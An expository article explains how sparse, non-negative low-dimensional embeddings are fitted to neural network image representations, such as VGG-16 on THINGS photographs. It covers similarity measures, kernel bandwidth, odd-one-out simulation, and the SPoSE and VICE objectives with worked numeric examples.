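# Low-dimensional embeddings of visual and semantic dimensions in neural network image representations

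## What an embedding of image representations is

A deep neural network for images turns each image into a long list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A low-dimensional embedding is a much shorter description of the same images, a table with one row per image and usually a few dozen columns. Researchers fit the values so that images with similar lists of numbers also get similar rows. People can often name a column after looking at the images with the highest values in it. Some names describe appearance ("round", "green"), and others describe a kind of thing or its meaning ("food-related"). The method began in psychology as a way to describe how people judge the similarity of objects, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks.

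### From an image to activations

A network consists of layers of units. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a value. A layer's activations for an image are the values of all its units. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit its task, so nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to.

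Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built networks with 16 to 19 layers of weights. One of them, VGG-16, is old but still common in cognitive neuroscience. *Aff-Wild Database and AffWildNet* (2019) describes its layout. An image of 224 by 224 pixels passes through thirteen convolutional layers, which apply three-by-three filters across the whole image. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the third has 1,000, one for each category in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network. Most research on embeddings starts at the second 4,096-unit layer, which is the penultimate layer, the last before the output. There, the network represents a photograph of a lime as a list of 4,096 activations.

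### Why single units are hard to read

The obvious way to find out what those numbers stand for is to look at the images that activate each unit most strongly. This sometimes works, but often the images have nothing evident in common. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a unit that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as a significant obstacle to understanding vision networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that larger models or datasets do not solve the problem by themselves. In that study, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, each time picking which of two images activated a unit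 more strongly.

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, a rotation alone can make units polysemantic even when the directions are all orthogonal.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that measures roundness and one that measures greenness. A lime gets the values (1, 1), a football (1, 0) and a lettuce (0, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the lime becomes (1.41, 0), the football (0.71, −0.71) and the lettuce (0.71, 0.71). The layer still holds the same information, but the first unit now responds to all three objects, and someone who inspected it alone would not conclude that it measures either roundness or greenness.

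### Similarities between images

The rotation doesn't change how the images relate to each other. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the values of two images unit by unit and adding the products. For the lime and the football it is 1 before and after the rotation, and for the football and the lettuce it is 0 both times.

A similarity matrix is a square table whose rows and columns list the same images in the same order and whose cells hold the similarity of each pair. (Neuroscientists more often store dissimilarities, with zeros along the diagonal, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes.) Because the matrix refers only to images, not to units, it has the same size and meaning for every system that processes those images. Researchers can therefore compare a brain region with a network, or one network with another,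 without working out which unit in the first corresponds to which unit in the second. *Representational geometry* calls this a "trick". Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, hereafter the 162-network study, uses this approach on a large scale. Single units have no fixed counterpart from one network to the next, but each of the 162 networks yields a matrix over the same 22,248 images, with about 247 million distinct pairs.

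The matrix doesn't show why two images are similar. A network may represent a dog as closer to a cow than to a car. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* that this could be because dogs and cows are animals, or natural things, or because of their shape or real-world size, or some property that nobody has thought of. An embedding is an attempt to split the similarity into such parts.

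### Rows, columns and loadings

Here is a very small embedding, with invented values.

| Image | "animal" | "food" | "round" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frog | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lime | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Doughnut | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Each row describes one image, each column is a dimension, and each value is the loading of that image on that dimension. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their rows, so we can see how much each dimension contributes. The similarity of lime and doughnut is 2.52, of which 1.80 (1.2 × 1.5) comes from "food" and 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) from "round". The similarity of lime and frog is 0.90, all of it from "green".

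The headings are somewhat suspect because a fitting procedure produces columns of numbers without names. People name the columns afterwards by looking at the images with the highest loadings, but a column is defined only by its loadings.

None of the loadings is negative, so dimensions can only add to a similarity, and a high loading always means that the property is present and counts. If negative loadings were allowed, another column could contribute −1.80 and cancel the 1.80 that lime and doughnut get from "food", leaving only the 0.72 from "round", as if it didn't matter that both are food. The constraint also solves much of the rotation problem. In the toy case above, the rotated version reproduced every similarity exactly but gave the football a value of −0.71. Forbidding negative values rules out that version and puts the football and the lettuce on separate axes. Real data are rarely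 so clean, so the constraint narrows the choice of columns but doesn't always settle it.

Half of the cells in the table are zero. A real embedding is sparse, meaning that most of its values are zero or close to it. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (hereafter the VGG-16 study), justify sparsity by observing that a real object typically has only a few characteristic properties. A lime, for example, is green and edible but not metallic, furry or used for transport. Sparsity also makes a column easier to name, because the name only has to fit the limited group of images whose values are not near zero. The two constraints may be what makes the columns readable, but this is not certain. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, a paper on a later fitting method, present it as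 a hypothesis of the researchers who first combined the constraints.

### Visual, semantic and mixed dimensions

Researchers usually sort dimensions by what their top images share. In the 162-network study, raters looked at the 64 images with the highest loadings on a dimension and labeled it "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". They chose "semantic" if the images shared an object or a concept, "visual" if the images looked alike without sharing one, and "neither" if they saw no pattern.

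In the VGG-16 study, the semantic dimensions include food, technology, home and softness. Softness counts as semantic because it is something one knows about an object more than something one sees in it. Round, green and stringy are visual dimensions, and one mixed dimension combines green with organic.

The border between visual and semantic dimensions is not sharp. Wood has a typical look, but being wooden is also a fact about what an object is made of, and objects made of the same material often belong to the same category. A dimension whose top images show wooden objects could therefore be labelled visual, semantic or both. A rater who chooses the label by judging only those images cannot be sure which of these properties drives the loadings.

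### Origins in research on human similarity judgements

Psychologists wanted such a table for people long before anyone fitted one to a network. One approach was to ask people to list the properties of objects. In a 2005 study, hundreds of participants named 2,526 properties for 541 objects, such as "is a tool" for a hammer. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, saw several weaknesses in these lists. The lists show whether an object has a property, but not to what degree. People also leave out much of what they know. For example, hardly anyone describing a tomato will mention that you can throw it.

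Their alternative was the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees photographs of three objects, without captions, and picks the one least like the other two. This is the same as choosing the most similar pair. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. A tomato probably goes with milk when the third object is a table, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk and wine may pair up. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because you can throw both. The table of invented values shows the same effect. The ball is the odd one out among lime, doughnut and tennis ball, but if the lion replaces the doughnut, the lime and ball become the closest pair.

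The objects came from THINGS, an image database by Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019). They systematically sampled 1,854 object concepts from the concrete, picturable nouns of American English and collected 26,107 photographs, at least twelve per concept. Even with one photograph per concept, there are more than a billion possible triplets. Zheng and colleagues had answers for 1.45 million of them, about 0.13%, and hypothesized that a short description of each object would be enough to predict the rest.

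Their method, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), adjusts non-negative loadings until the dot products predict people's choices, with a penalty that pushes loadings towards zero. The resulting embedding had 49 dimensions. It predicted the choice correctly on 63.7% of new triplets. Guessing gives 33%, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 67%. A typical object had non-zero loadings on 14 of the 49 dimensions, and no object had them on more than 29. One dimension picked out animals, others metal or wooden things, and another red things.

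*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) followed this up with a fuller study of about 5,000 participants. In an accompanying commentary, *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber (2020) reports that new participants gave most of the 49 dimensions consistent names, and that six to eleven dimensions, a different set for each object, preserved 95 to 99% of the model's performance.

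The dimensions depend on what people compare. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used 600 photographs of materials instead of objects and derived 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements. One was "green" again, and another was "repetitive", which describes a texture.

In the VGG-16 study, Mahner and colleagues used the network's activations to simulate choices in the odd-one-out task. For any three images, they computed the dot product of the penultimate-layer activations for each pair, treated the pair with the largest value as the most similar, and recorded the remaining image as the odd one out. They then fitted one embedding to these simulated choices and another to 4.7 million human choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68. Many dimensions in both were easy to name, but visual properties weighed more heavily in the network's. The 162-network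 study decomposes the similarity matrix directly, without simulating choices.

### What a dimension might reveal about a network

When researchers study people, the choices are most of the evidence they have, so a dimension that predicts those choices is a hypothesis about something they cannot observe. Zheng and colleagues add that people know far more about objects than the task reveals. In a network, however, researchers can inspect all 4,096 activations and the weights behind them. An embedding describes these activations in less detail, using dimensions that people can name, and adds no new measurements.

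Suppose a researcher fits an embedding to VGG-16 and finds a column whose highest-scoring images show pizzas, salads and doughnuts. Some direction in the activations may track food, whatever the food looks like. Or the column may follow a mixture of colours and textures that goes with food in these photographs but not in others. Even a column that tracked food in any set of photographs might have no effect on the category the network outputs. Mahner and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because VGG-16 dimensions that seemed perfectly interpretable differed substantially from human ones in a direct comparison. A dimension labelled "food" may therefore partly reflect the photographs, the fitting method or the person who chose the name, rather than the network.

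## Choosing the images, the layer and the similarity measure

Before fitting an embedding, a researcher has to choose which images to show the network, which layer to record and how to calculate the similarity of two images. Each choice affects which dimensions the researcher can find, because together they determine the similarity matrix, and an embedding can only represent differences present in that matrix.

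### The images

For the VGG-16 study, Mahner and colleagues used 24,102 photographs from THINGS, 13 for each of its 1,854 objects. The human participants had judged only one photograph per object, but a network can easily process more, and the extra photographs gave a more precise estimate of its representation. For the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues used 12 photographs per object. They chose THINGS for that study because it covers a broad range of objects, is not part of the common training sets, and comes with brain recordings and human judgements for the same objects.

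It helps to have several photographs of each object. If the only photograph of a lime shows it on a white plate, a high loading on some dimension could be due to the lime or the plate. With a dozen photographs on different backgrounds, a researcher can check whether the loading stays high without the plate.

A property that is the same in every image cannot become a useful dimension. For example, photographs in THINGS are centred on one object. A network may have activations that distinguish a single object from a crowd, but in a set without crowds they would be about the same for every image. They would add about the same amount to the dot product of every pair, so they would not change which of three images is the odd one out. Decomposing the matrix directly could at most produce a column with nearly equal loadings for every image, which nobody could name from its top images.

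Properties that always occur together in the image set can merge into one dimension. For example, if all plants in the set are green and nothing else is, image i might have a loading of pᵢ on "plant" and always half that on "green". The two columns then contribute pᵢpⱼ + 0.25pᵢpⱼ = 1.25pᵢpⱼ to the similarity of images i and j. A single column with loadings of √1.25 pᵢ ≈ 1.12pᵢ contributes the same amount. A penalty on the sum of the loadings, like the one in SPoSE, favours the single column, because each image then adds 1.12pᵢ to the sum instead of 1.5pᵢ. Adding photographs of green cars and autumn leaves would separate the two properties. The "green and organic" dimension of VGG-16 may have arisen in this way, although the network itself may also combine the two.

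The number of images that share a property also matters. In a set of 1,000 images, 200 animals form 19,900 pairs, or 4% of all pairs, but 20 animals form only 190, or 0.04%. If a fitting method minimises the total error over all pairs, a column for animals therefore reduces that error about a hundred times less when the set has a tenth as many animals.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the selection of items can matter, though for speech instead of images. They tested whether trained speech models represent vowels better than simple, non-learned descriptions of the sound do. Two resonance frequencies of the vocal tract give each vowel a known position in a plane, so they scored 27 representations in fifteen languages by how well their distances between vowels matched the distances in that plane. The trained models scored 0.0545 higher.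 Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping the number fixed, changed this gap by 0.146 on average, while going from five vowels to 28 changed it by only 0.005. This suggests that adding more images of the same kind may not fix a poorly chosen set, but the study compared whole matrices and did not recover dimensions from them.

### The layer

Each layer of a network yields its own similarity matrix. For the VGG-16 study, Mahner and colleagues chose the penultimate layer because it is closest to the network's behaviour and because its similarities matched human ones better than those of the other layers they examined. The 162-network study used the same layer because it is the final stage of representation, where a network combines conceptual information with fine perceptual detail to produce its output.

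The choice of layer makes some results more likely than others. VGG-16 calculates the score for each ImageNet category as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. This only works if those activations already separate the categories fairly well, so finding dimensions for kinds of objects there isn't very surprising. If researchers select a layer because it resembles human judgements, its dimensions will probably look more human than those of the network as a whole.

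Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis of 162 networks at 10%, 50% and 90% of each network's depth, and found that semantic dimensions become more common towards the output. They describe relative depth as a heuristic. Networks vary widely in number of layers, and the layer halfway through a short network may not have the same function as the layer halfway through a long one.

Earlier layers need an extra step because a convolutional filter produces a value at every position in the image. The first block of VGG-16, with 64 filters and 224 by 224 positions, yields 3.2 million values per image. Comparing these position by position would make a dog on the left look very different from the same dog on the right. The usual solution is global average pooling, which replaces all the values of a filter with their average. In VGG-16, this reduces an image to 64 numbers in the first convolutional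 block, 256 in the third and 512 in the fifth. The averages show how much of a pattern an image contains but not where, so an embedding of them will contain little information about layout. One strong edge in a corner can also give the same average as faint edges all over the image.

Many layers also end with a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. A researcher can record the activations before or after this step. After it, all activations are zero or positive, which affects the choice of similarity measure.

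### Three measures of similarity

Let x and y be the activations of two images in a layer with n units. In this notation, the dot product is

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x · x)

The radial-basis-function kernel, or RBF kernel, starts from the Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖, the straight-line distance between the two points:

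k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Its value is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls.

These measures can rank the similarities between three images differently. For example, a layer with two units might have the activations a = (4, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (1, 2) for the three images.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance | RBF kernel (σ = 1.2) |
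|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| a and c | 6 | 0.65 | 3.16 | 0.03 |
| b and c | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Odd one out | b | a | a | a |

The dot product pairs a with c and leaves b as the odd one out, while the other measures pair b with c and leave a as the odd one out.

The reason is that a dot product equals the cosine multiplied by both lengths. Vector a has length 4.12, compared with 1.41 for b and 2.24 for c, so a gets high dot products even with vectors that point in a rather different direction. The dot product of b with a is 5, while the dot product of b with itself is only 2. The cosine ignores length, so (4, 1) and (8, 2) count as identical. Euclidean distance depends on both length and direction. If a researcher first scales every vector to length 1, the squared distance becomes 2 − 2cos(x, y), and all the measures put the pairs in the same order.

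The VGG-16 study used dot products without such scaling, so in its simulated choices, an image that activates the layer strongly overall is more likely to end up in the most similar pair. A dimension fitted to these choices could partly reflect how strongly the layer responded, as well as which units responded.

The measures also differ in whether they can be negative. An embedding has no negative loadings, so the dot product of two of its rows can't reproduce a similarity below zero. The dot product and the cosine of activations are never negative if the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, but can be negative if the activations have both signs. The RBF kernel is never negative. In Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), a method that decomposes similarity matrices directly, Mahner and colleagues therefore use the dot product for non-negative features and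 the RBF kernel for signed ones. The 162-network study uses the RBF kernel for every network, including 51 transformers, whose final activations usually have both signs.

Simulating odd-one-out choices works even when some similarities are negative, because it only requires finding the largest of three.

Preprocessing can also produce negative values. If a researcher subtracts each unit's average from the three vectors above, the dot product becomes −1.89 for a and b, −2.22 for a and c, and 0.78 for b and c. Now a is the odd one out by the dot product too. The distances haven't changed, so the RBF kernel gives the same values as before.

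### The bandwidth of the kernel

In the table, the kernel value for a and b is 0.04. With a bandwidth σ of 3 instead of 1.2, it would be 0.61. The order of the pairs is the same at any bandwidth, because the kernel always falls as distance grows. If a researcher used the kernel to simulate odd-one-out choices, the bandwidth would make no difference. But it makes a large difference to a method designed to reproduce the values in the matrix.

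Activations are larger in some networks than in others, so no single σ would suit all of them. Researchers therefore set σ to the median distance between images multiplied by a factor α. For the three vectors the median distance is 3, so σ = 1.2 corresponds to α = 0.4.

In any network, two images at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−1/(2α²)), which is 0.61 for α = 1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.04 for α = 0.4. With α = 0.4, at least half of all pairs have a similarity of 0.04 or less, so the matrix mostly records which images are close neighbours. A larger bandwidth gives more weight to broad differences between distant groups.

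Very large and very small bandwidths are not useful. If the bandwidth is very large, all similarities approach 1, and a single column of ones reproduces the similarity matrix almost perfectly without distinguishing any images. If it is very small, each image is similar only to itself, and a few dozen columns cannot reproduce the resulting matrix for thousands of images.

For the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues tried eight multipliers from 0.1 to 1.0 on each network and fitted the embedding from five random starting points for each multiplier. They measured how much of the variance in the matrix the embedding explained and how well the columns from different starting points agreed. As the multiplier grew, explained variance rose and agreement fell. When many pairs of images have nearly the same similarity, the matrix only weakly constrains how the images are divided among columns,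 so different starting points produce different columns.

They then chose the multiplier with the highest harmonic mean of the two measures. The harmonic mean is low when either measure is low. For example, it is 0.45 for measures of 0.9 and 0.3, but 0.6 when both are 0.6. The best multiplier was consistently near 0.4 to 0.5, whether the embedding had 10 dimensions or 200. Mahner and colleagues therefore fixed the multiplier at 0.4 for SRF.

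Agreement between starting points was one of the criteria for choosing the bandwidth, so high agreement in the final embeddings partly reflects that choice. Explained variance is also hard to compare between bandwidths because a smoother matrix is easier to reproduce.

### What the matrix discards and plays down

Like the dot products in the example of the lime and the football, cosines and distances stay the same when the activations are rotated or reflected. Nobody can therefore tell from the similarity matrix alone whether a dimension corresponds to one unit or to a combination of thousands. With the RBF kernel, adding the same vector to every image's activations doesn't change the matrix either.

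Other information remains in the matrix but has little influence on it. Suppose one unit varies between 0 and 10 across the images and another between 0 and 0.1. The first can contribute as much as 100 to a squared distance and the second at most 0.01, so an embedding will probably miss whatever the second unit encodes, even if it matters for the network's output. Mahner and colleagues present this emphasis on units that vary more as an advantage, since the matrix reflects the structure along which the images differ. A researcher could rescale all units to the same spread, but that would also amplify units that contain mostly noise.

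With dot products, both a unit's average value and its spread across images affect the similarities. A unit whose value is close to 5 for every image adds about 25 to every similarity, although it hardly distinguishes the images.

### How much the choice of measure changes conclusions

Most of the recent research on this question concerns the score used at a later step to compare the representations of two networks, or of a network and a brain. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that different scores can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike, and proposes combining several scores.

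Part of this debate is about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that raw scores can be systematically biased when the data have many dimensions and the sample is limited. According to the 162-network study, which cites this work, network width and depth can inflate the scores, and networks mainly agree on which images are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that a rise in one score does not show that representations have converged in every respect, because each score preserves different relations between the images.

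However, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that the measure had no major influence on similarity estimates as long as the dataset stayed the same, although it cites several studies that found a substantial influence. In the vowel study, all three measures that Khaous and Wisniewski tried showed an advantage of the same sign and order of magnitude for trained models, and the selection of vowels mattered much more than the measure.

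These results do not show whether the columns of an embedding would change if the dot product were replaced with the cosine or the RBF kernel. Two similarity matrices can be alike overall and still differ in the pairs that define a particular dimension. To find out, a researcher would have to refit the embedding with another measure, using the same images and layer, and check which columns reappear.

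## Fitting the embedding to simulated odd-one-out choices

After choosing a similarity measure, a researcher can fit the embedding either to the similarity matrix or to odd-one-out choices derived from it. Mahner and colleagues used choices in their VGG-16 study because the human data consist of choices and they wanted to describe the network and people with the same method.

### From similarities to choices

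Mahner and colleagues drew random triplets of photographs and calculated the dot product of each pair's penultimate-layer activations, taken after the ReLU. The pair with the largest dot product counted as the most similar, which made the third photograph the odd one out. For example, if the dot products were 310 for a lime and a tennis ball, 280 for the lime and a loaf of bread, and 90 for the ball and the bread, the odd one out would be the bread. Only that choice, not the three dot products, would be used to fit the embedding.

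VGG-16 only produces activations. The researchers apply a rule to these activations to pick the odd one out, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same three photographs.

The photographs form about 2.3 trillion triplets (24,102 × 24,101 × 24,100 / 6). Mahner and colleagues sampled 20 million of them, or about one in 117,000. Each photograph appears in about 2,500 of the sampled triplets, but roughly four in five pairs of photographs never appear together, because there are 290 million possible pairs and the sample contains only 60 million. The embedding has to predict the similarity of the unseen pairs from how each photograph compares with others. For example, a lime and a lettuce may never share a triplet, but if both are often paired with other green things, both will get high loadings on "green", and the dot product of their rows will be high.

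### The probability of a choice

The fitting procedure needs a rule that converts loadings into a prediction. Let xᵢ be the row of loadings for image i. In SPoSE, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair among images i, j and k is

p(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

This is the softmax function. It makes all three values positive by taking exponentials, then divides each by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

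For example, in an embedding with the dimensions "round", "green" and "food", the lime might have the loadings (1, 1, 1), the tennis ball (1, 1, 0) and the bread (0, 0, 1).

| Most similar pair | Dot product | Exponential | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime and tennis ball | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | Bread |
| Lime and bread | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | Tennis ball |
| Tennis ball and bread | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | Lime |

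The lime shares two properties with the ball and one with the bread, so the bread is the most likely odd one out.

Scaling up the loadings makes the prediction more certain. If we double every loading, the dot products become 8, 4 and 0, and the probability for bread rises from 0.67 to 0.98. Zheng and colleagues set no upper limit on the loadings, so that the model could represent pairs that people would group together whatever the third object was. They also tried replacing the dot product with Euclidean distance, which gave similar but slightly worse results.

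The same person may answer differently on another day, and different people may disagree, so Zheng and colleagues treated each human answer as partly random and the probabilities as a description of that randomness. Simulated choices have no such randomness, so a probability of 0.67 for VGG-16 only describes how well a few dozen dimensions predict the network's answer.

If an embedding predicted every choice correctly, doubling its loadings would always improve the fit, so the choices alone would not limit how large the loadings become. In practice some predictions are wrong, and Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that large loadings make these predictions overconfident, which worsens the fit.

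### The SPoSE objective

SPoSE looks for the non-negative loadings that minimise

−Σₛ log p(chosen pair in triplet s) + λ Σᵢ Σ_f xᵢ_f

where s runs over the triplets, i over the images and f over the dimensions.

The first term measures how badly the embedding predicts the choices. In the example, using natural logarithms, it is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.41 if the recorded odd one out is the bread, but −log 0.09 ≈ 2.41 if it is the lime. The second term is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of all loadings. A larger λ makes more loadings zero, but too large a λ makes the predictions worse. Zheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of the triplets and chose the λ that gave the best predictions for them.

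The loadings start at random values and change in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the total. We can work out what the lime triplet contributes to one step if the recorded odd one out is the bread:

- The lime's loadings on "round" and "green" go up, because it shares them with the ball. Its loading on "food" goes down, because it shares that with the bread.
- The ball's loadings on "round" and "green" go up, and so does its loading on "food", since that would also make it more similar to the lime.
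- The bread's loading on "food" goes down. Its other two loadings would go down as well, but they are already zero.

The increase in the ball's "food" loading is a mistake, and it shows why one triplet is not enough. Triplets in which the ball and a pizza appear but are not the chosen pair will push that loading back down. The penalty also pushes every positive loading down with the same force at each step, regardless of its size, so a loading stays above zero only if enough triplets support it.

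### How VICE changes the objective

Mahner and colleagues used VICE for both the network and the human choices. VICE keeps the softmax probability but replaces the penalty and represents each loading differently.

VICE fits a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each loading, treating it as a normal distribution rather than the single number used in SPoSE. At each step, the program draws a random value from every distribution, applies a ReLU to set negative values to zero, calculates the choice probabilities from the result, and adjusts μ and σ. If the lime's loading on "green" has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, most draws will fall between 0.8 and 1.2. If its loading on "metallic" has a mean of −0.3 and the same standard deviation, nearly every draw will be negative and become zero. After fitting, the program applies a ReLU to each mean and uses the result as the loading.

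Let X be the table of loadings, q(X) the fitted distribution and n the number of triplets. VICE minimises the average, over random draws of X from q, of

(1/n) [log q(X) − log p(X)] − (1/n) Σₛ log p(chosen pair in triplet s | X)

The last part is the same prediction error as in SPoSE, averaged over triplets.

The term log q(X) is high when the distributions are narrow, so minimising it favours wide ones. Without this term, the standard deviations would tend to shrink to zero, because random variation in the loadings usually makes predictions worse. The term leaves a loading with a small standard deviation only if the triplets determine that loading closely. VICE uses these standard deviations to select which columns to remove, and in the VGG-16 study this reduced the 150 initial columns to 70.

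The term log p(X) replaces the sparsity penalty. Here p(X) is the prior, a distribution that describes which loadings are plausible before the procedure uses any choices. The penalty in SPoSE is equivalent to an exponential prior, which falls off smoothly from zero. When Muttenthaler and colleagues plotted the loadings of the two most important SPoSE dimensions, they found a different shape, with a sharp peak at zero and a low, wide spread of larger values. They therefore chose a spike-and-slab prior, a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero:

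p(x) = π N(x; 0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(x; 0, σ²_slab)

The narrow spike covers loadings for properties that an object doesn't have, while the wide slab covers loadings for properties it has to varying degrees. The weight π is the prior probability that a loading comes from the spike.

For human judgements of THINGS objects, the best settings were σ_spike = 0.125, σ_slab = 0.5 and π = 0.6. With these values, raising a loading from 0 to 0.25 adds 1.42 to the penalty, −log p(X). Going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 1.02, and going from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.63. In SPoSE, every increase of 0.25 adds the same penalty. The VICE prior thus gives a large penalty for moving a loading away from zero and a smaller one for raising it further to a moderate value, but the penalty for each increase grows again when loadings are very large.

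The new prior matters most when data are scarce, because the formula divides it by the number of triplets. On the full set of about 1.5 million human choices, VICE and SPoSE predicted new choices equally well. With only 5% of the data, SPoSE did barely better than guessing, while VICE did much better. The full human set had roughly 16 training triplets per loading, and the VGG-16 study had about 12. By this rough measure, I expect the two methods to predict the network's choices about equally well, though their columns could still differ.

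### How well the embedding fits

To measure the fit, Mahner and colleagues used the embedding to calculate a similarity for every pair of images, defined as the probability of choosing that pair, averaged over all possible third images. They then correlated these similarities with those from the original activations. The network's embedding captured 84.03% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.92.

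The human embedding captured 82.85% of the variance in a much smaller matrix. This matrix covers 48 objects, and earlier participants had judged every possible triplet of them. Because human answers vary, even a perfect model could not reproduce the matrix exactly. The human embedding captured 91.20% of the variance that a model could explain given this noise.

The simulated choices have no noise of this kind, so the gap between 84.03% and 100% reflects real differences between the embedding and the activations. Some of it may be structure that 70 dimensions cannot represent or that the sampled triplets did not reveal. Some may arise because choice probabilities and dot products are on different scales and need not be linearly related. On these figures, the human embedding comes closer to its limit than the network's does, although a comparison between 48 objects and thousands of photographs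 is only rough.

### Whether 20 million triplets are enough

Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a formula for the number of triplets that guarantees good predictions. It applies to embeddings whose loadings are rounded to a few levels, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. For m images, d dimensions and k + 1 levels, the number of triplets n should satisfy

n ≥ [m d log(k + 1) + log(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated gap between the error rate on the training triplets and the error rate on all triplets, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and k = 4, which gives n ≥ 50 (m d log 5 + log 1000). For 24,102 images and 70 dimensions, the minimum is about 136 million triplets, nearly seven times as many as Mahner and colleagues used.

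The fit may still be good, because the formula gives a number of triplets that is sufficient in the worst case, and a smaller number may also be enough. For a single embedding fixed in advance, the probability that the training error is misleading by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²n), and about 350 triplets are enough. The number in the formula is much larger because the fitting procedure picks its embedding after using the triplets, so the guarantee has to hold for every embedding it could have picked. With five levels, there are 5 to the power of 1,687,140 of them. The proof adds up their failure probabilities as if no two ever failed together, but two embeddings that differ in one loading make almost the same predictions and fail on almost the same samples. The count also includes vast numbers of non-sparse embeddings that the procedure would never choose.

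Human data also suggest that the formula overestimates how many triplets are needed. For 1,854 objects and 45 dimensions, it gives about 6.7 million. Muttenthaler and colleagues had about 1.5 million, and VICE still predicted 63.8% of new choices correctly, close to the limit of about 67%.

Other theory gives much smaller estimates of the number of judgements needed. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) fitted a three-dimensional embedding of 30 words to 3,600 judgements, which it estimated was about ten times the minimum. The VICE formula would require about 7,600. The comparison is rough because the task and model were somewhat different. Participants chose which of two words was closer to a third, and the embedding used distances.

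A network also allows a simpler check, because simulating new choices takes very little compute. Once the embedding is fixed, a researcher can test it on triplets that were not used to fit it, and the formula for a single embedding applies. With about 35,000 new triplets, the true error rate would be at most one percentage point above the observed rate, with 99.9% probability. Neither this test nor the larger bound shows that the columns are the right ones, since different sets of columns can predict the same choices.

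### What hard choices lose and gain

With a network, unlike with people, the researcher knows every similarity exactly and then replaces it with a less informative answer.

Each choice records which pair of images is most similar, but not by how much. Dot products of 310, 309 and 90 produce the same choice as 310, 91 and 90, and both choices count equally in the fit. Showing a pair with many different third images recovers some of this information, because a moderately similar pair is chosen less often than a highly similar one. But even all 2.3 trillion choices would reveal only the order of the similarities. For example, squaring every dot product would change the similarities greatly without changing any choice.

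Random sampling also loses information, mainly about fine distinctions. With 13 photographs per object, only about 30,000 of the 20 million triplets contain two photographs of the same object, and only about five contain three. The choices therefore provide little direct evidence about what distinguishes one photograph of a lime from another. Zheng and colleagues noted a similar limitation in the human data and suggested collecting more triplets to capture distinctions within categories. For a network, a researcher could sample such triplets more often.

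In the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues avoided both losses by decomposing the similarity matrix directly.

Simulating choices is useful mainly because it puts the network's data in the same format as the human data. Mahner and colleagues could then fit both embeddings with the same probability rule, prior and procedure, so a difference between the embeddings is less likely to come from the method. If they had decomposed a matrix for the network and fitted choices for people, a dimension missing from one embedding might have reflected the difference in method.

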